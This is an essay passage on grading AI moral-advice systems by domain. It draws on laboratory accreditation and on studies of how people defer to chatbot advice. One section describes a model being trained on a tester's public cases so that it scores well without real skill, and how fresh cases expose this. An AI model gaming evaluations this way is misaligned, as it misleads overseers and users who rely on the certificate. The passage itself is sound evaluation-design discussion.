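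The judge gave contradictory verdicts about dying patients when the tester asked each question in opposite forms. The council could discard those verdicts, but the adjudicators split nine to nine over the remaining disputes, so following the other verdicts would gain nothing. The judge's lists of considerations are still useful to a family that might overlook something.

Laboratories similarly separate a measurement from their opinion about what it means. European Accreditation (2023) publishes separate guidance on how accreditors should assess such opinions, so that customers can't misunderstand them. A judge's arguments need a separate assessment too, because a judge can be good at finding reasons and bad at weighing them.

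On punishment, adjudicators who are right 80% of the time would prefer the judge's verdict in about 20% of disputes even if it was wrong in every one. They preferred it in 7 of the 35 disputes, or 20%. The judge's arguments are no safer to use than its verdicts, because councillors would have to check every claim about deterrence first.

### The same judge under one pass mark

Suppose the tester had published only whether the judge reached 85% agreement with the majority.

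| Domain | Agreement | 85% required overall | 85% required in each domain | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | 96% | Pass | Pass | Rely on it |
| Farming practices | 70% | Pass | Fail | One voice |
| Care of the dying | 88% | Pass | Pass | Arguments only |
| Punishment | 90% | Pass | Pass | Do not use it |
| All four | 86% | Pass | | |

With a pass mark of 85%, Judge D would have passed, and the council could have consulted it about evicting families. With a pass mark of 90%, it would have failed, and new councillors would have lost some good advice about conflicts of interest. Applying the 85% mark to each domain separately doesn't help much, because the judge then fails on farming, where it mostly does better than people, and passes on punishment, where it mostly does worse.

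### Where the comparison with laboratories and medicines fails

A chemist can check a laboratory by sending it water with a known amount of lead, and researchers in a drug trial can count how many patients recover. For most farming questions, our tester has only her adjudicators' opinions. An accreditor could approve her laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025, but that would show that she runs her tests competently, not that her adjudicators are right about calves. She should therefore state on the certificate who they were and how she measured their accuracy.

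Prescription drugs also reach patients through a doctor, who has examined the patient and is accountable for any off-label prescription. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to stop her father's treatment has nobody in that role. A council with a legal officer has someone closer to it, so the same certificate might be safe for a council but unsafe for the public.

Finally, a water sample arrives with a request for a particular test, while people rarely attach a domain to a moral question.

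### Questions in two domains or none

The prisoner who asks for help to die falls under both punishment and care of the dying, so under the lower-grade rule the doctor shouldn't consult Judge D about him. The rule is cautious because the judge's record on dying patients may not hold for patients who are also murderers. But it also excludes some good advice. If the council wants to know how heavily to fine a farmer for mistreating his calves, the question falls under punishment, so the judge's record on farming no longer counts. The council can instead ask the judge whether the treatment was wrong and set the fine itself.

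Some questions only seem to belong to a safe domain. Suppose a councillor asks whether she has a conflict of interest in voting to evict a family whose son burgled her house. The judge may tell her that she can vote, and add that the eviction is a fair deterrent. Its top grade on conflicts of interest doesn't cover its verdict on the eviction, which belongs to another domain.

A program could sort questions automatically, but even a fairly accurate one would give the top grade, "rely on it", to many answers that should not have it. Suppose the program recognises 90% of questions about conflicts of interest and mistakes 10% of questions about punishment for questions about conflicts of interest. If people ask 200 questions of each kind, it will give the top grade to 180 answers about conflicts of interest and 20 about punishment. If they ask 1,000 questions about punishment instead, it will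 give the top grade to 100 of those answers, more than a third of all the answers with that grade. The tester should therefore test the sorting program too, on the mix of questions people actually ask.

### When the developer changes the model

Medical laboratories face a similar problem. UKAS's *Guidance for ISO 15189:2022 accredited medical laboratories* (2026) lists changes that normally require a new application, including equipment that works on a different principle, new software pipelines for genetic data, and new types of sample for an existing test. Upgrades to key software don't normally need an application, but UKAS is still likely to assess them. Until it has, the laboratory can't claim accreditation for the changed activity.

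By analogy, a newly trained model should need a new certificate. A new language resembles a new type of sample, since models' moral verdicts can vary between languages. A small update or a change to the instructions might need only a quick check. But UKAS gives a normal lead time of about three months for an application. If a developer releases a new version every two months, a certificate that takes that long would always describe an old version.

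When the model is updated, the tester can save time by rerunning the old cases and adjudicating only the verdicts that changed. Suppose version 4.1 changes 5% of its verdicts when she repeats the test, but version 4.2 departs from 4.1's verdicts in 15% of cases, or 60 of the 400 on farming. She suspends the farming grade and sends those 60 to adjudicators. The other 340 don't need new adjudication, though the model's reasons for them may have changed. If the developer won't tell her when it updates the model, she can certify only a fixed copy that the council runs itself.

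### Training to the certificate

A developer who wants a better grade on farming can train its model on farming cases. This is welcome if the model learns to notice what people overlook, but it may learn only the answers to the tester's cases, or the kind of answer her adjudicators like. The tester can check whether the model has only learned the answers to her cases by writing new ones. If the model is right on 95% of 400 cases that have been public for a year and on 80% of 100 new cases of the same difficulty, the difference is much too large to be due to chance, and she should base the grade on the 80%.

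Test cases are hard to keep secret when a model runs on a company's computers, because the tester has to send them to the company. She needs either the company's agreement not to keep them or a fresh set for each test.

Training for the certified domains can also make the judge worse in the others without anybody noticing. The tester should try a few cases from outside the certificate on every new version and ask the developer what share of real questions fall into each domain. UKAS expects a laboratory that is often asked for a non-accredited test to add that test to its scope eventually. Similarly, the tester should next test the untested domain that people ask about most. Somebody other than the developer may have to pay for this. Kadiyala and colleagues suggest the same for off-label drugs and propose both public and private funding.

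### Who draws the domains

Under a flexible scope, a laboratory proposes the limits and UKAS decides whether to accept them. A similar division would suit moral judges, because a developer that drew its own domains could easily hide a weakness. For example, it could merge punishment and conflicts of interest into one domain called "public administration", in which Judge D agrees with the majority on 744 of 800 cases, or 93%.

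The council shouldn't draw the domains alone either. It might file evictions under housing, where nobody would think to ask about innocent relatives. A tenants' group would probably object to that, so the tester should publish her draft domains before she collects any verdicts and invite comments from people the verdicts would affect. A welfare charity could comment on behalf of animals, but like the farmers, it has a stake in the result.

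### How people take moral advice from AI

A certificate by domain is useful only if people trust the judge more in the domains where it has done well. The best evidence on whether they do is discouraging. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments on how British participants responded to advice about everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then learns he could get $300 online.

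The second experiment is the most relevant because it varied the adviser's record. The 490 participants judged a dilemma, then had three exchanges with a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. When one participant asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Everyone then saw sensible-looking advice, either selfish or altruistic, about the original dilemma and judged it again.

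Participants clearly noticed the bad record. On a 100-point scale, they rated the useless adviser about 71 points lower than the good one, and at the end they said they were less willing to follow its advice. Yet it influenced them just as much. How far people's answers moved differed by about 24 points between selfish and altruistic advice when the adviser had a good record, and by about 29 points when it had a bad one. Allowing for chance, a good record could have added about five points to this difference at most.

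The label on the advice also had little effect on people's answers. In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that they thought came from either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice moved their answers by a similar amount under either label.

In the third, the chatbot advised 663 people to make the selfish choice and gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops can become sentient. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none. People's answers moved about seven points towards the advice when it came with no reasons, and about seven points away from it when the reasons were absurd. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to one answer at a time, as long as it seems good enough. Judge D's verdict on the eviction would probably seem good enough to many people, since deterrence is a familiar reason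 for punishment.

None of the participants saw a certificate, though. Three odd replies from a chatbot are a much smaller record than 400 tested cases, and an official warning might influence people more than a bad first impression. But people who said they were less willing to follow an adviser followed it anyway, so a tester can't find out whether her certificate works by asking users if they understand it.

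### Distrust and conformity

People also say they distrust AI moral advisers in general. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four experiments by Simon Myers and Jim Everett with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted human advisers more than AI advisers, even when both gave the same advice. They were particularly wary of advisers, human or AI, who would harm some people for the greater good or put a larger number of strangers before those close to them. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with the AI more than with a human in future.

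This kind of distrust doesn't depend on a judge's record. It might protect people from a judge that would evict a family to deter thieves. But it might also lead them to reject good advice about calves because that advice gives weight to the interests of strangers of another species. A certificate would have to raise trust in the judge on farming and lower it on punishment, which a general warning about AI can't do.

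Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, studied how far people give in to verdicts that go against common moral opinion. The researchers, from a laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, gave 165 people 18 trolley-style dilemmas. One group heard six actors give the same unpopular answers on a video call. A second group heard those answers from what it believed was an AI system, and a third heard them from the supposed AI with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. The rest answered alone.

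On an index where lower numbers mean more conformity, the group that heard the actors scored 1.12, the group that heard the AI's reasons scored 1.23, and the group that heard only the AI's answers scored 1.56. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. But 56% of the answers people gave aloud in front of the actors differed from what they wrote privately, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. So the people who followed the AI seem to have been persuaded, while many who followed the actors seem to have been only avoiding embarrassment. Each group had only about 41 people, so the exact figures may not replicate.

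The reasons made a difference here but not in Landes and colleagues' third experiment. This may be because the laptop advice was acceptable without any defence, while the unpopular answers looked like mistakes until somebody defended them. Several people who heard only the AI's answers said in interviews that it must be poorly trained. If that is the reason, arguments matter most when a verdict looks wrong, and they would make people more likely to accept a judge's errors as well as the verdicts where it is ahead of popular opinion.

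That is a problem for the "arguments only" grade. A family that asks Judge D for arguments about a dying father may also see the judge's verdict, and a bare recommendation was enough to sway people in the laptop experiment. If the family sees arguments for only one side, it may be persuaded without hearing the other. In this domain, the judge should therefore give the best case for each option and leave out its verdict.

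### Putting the grade next to the answer

If people defer one answer at a time, the grade should appear with each answer. Laboratories already do something like this. They have to mark non-accredited results in the report as well as leave them out of the schedule. A chatbot could put "tested, and usually wrong on questions like this" directly above a verdict on punishment. Landes and colleagues found that people discount an answer that contains obvious nonsense, so they might also discount one that carries an obvious warning. But a warning is easier to ignore than nonsense, and people may stop noticing one they see every day.

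A version of the second experiment could test this. One group would see Judge D's grade next to each answer, another would read the certificate beforehand, and a third would see neither. Each person would judge one case, with advice about either a conflict of interest or a punishment. If the grades work, people should move further towards the advice on the conflict of interest than towards the advice on the punishment, and the gap should be larger than in the group that saw no grades. Landes and colleagues calculated that they needed about 120 people for each combination of conditions, so the six combinations here would take about 720. If labelled advice about punishment still moved people as much as unlabelled advice did, the developer should make the judge withhold those verdicts.
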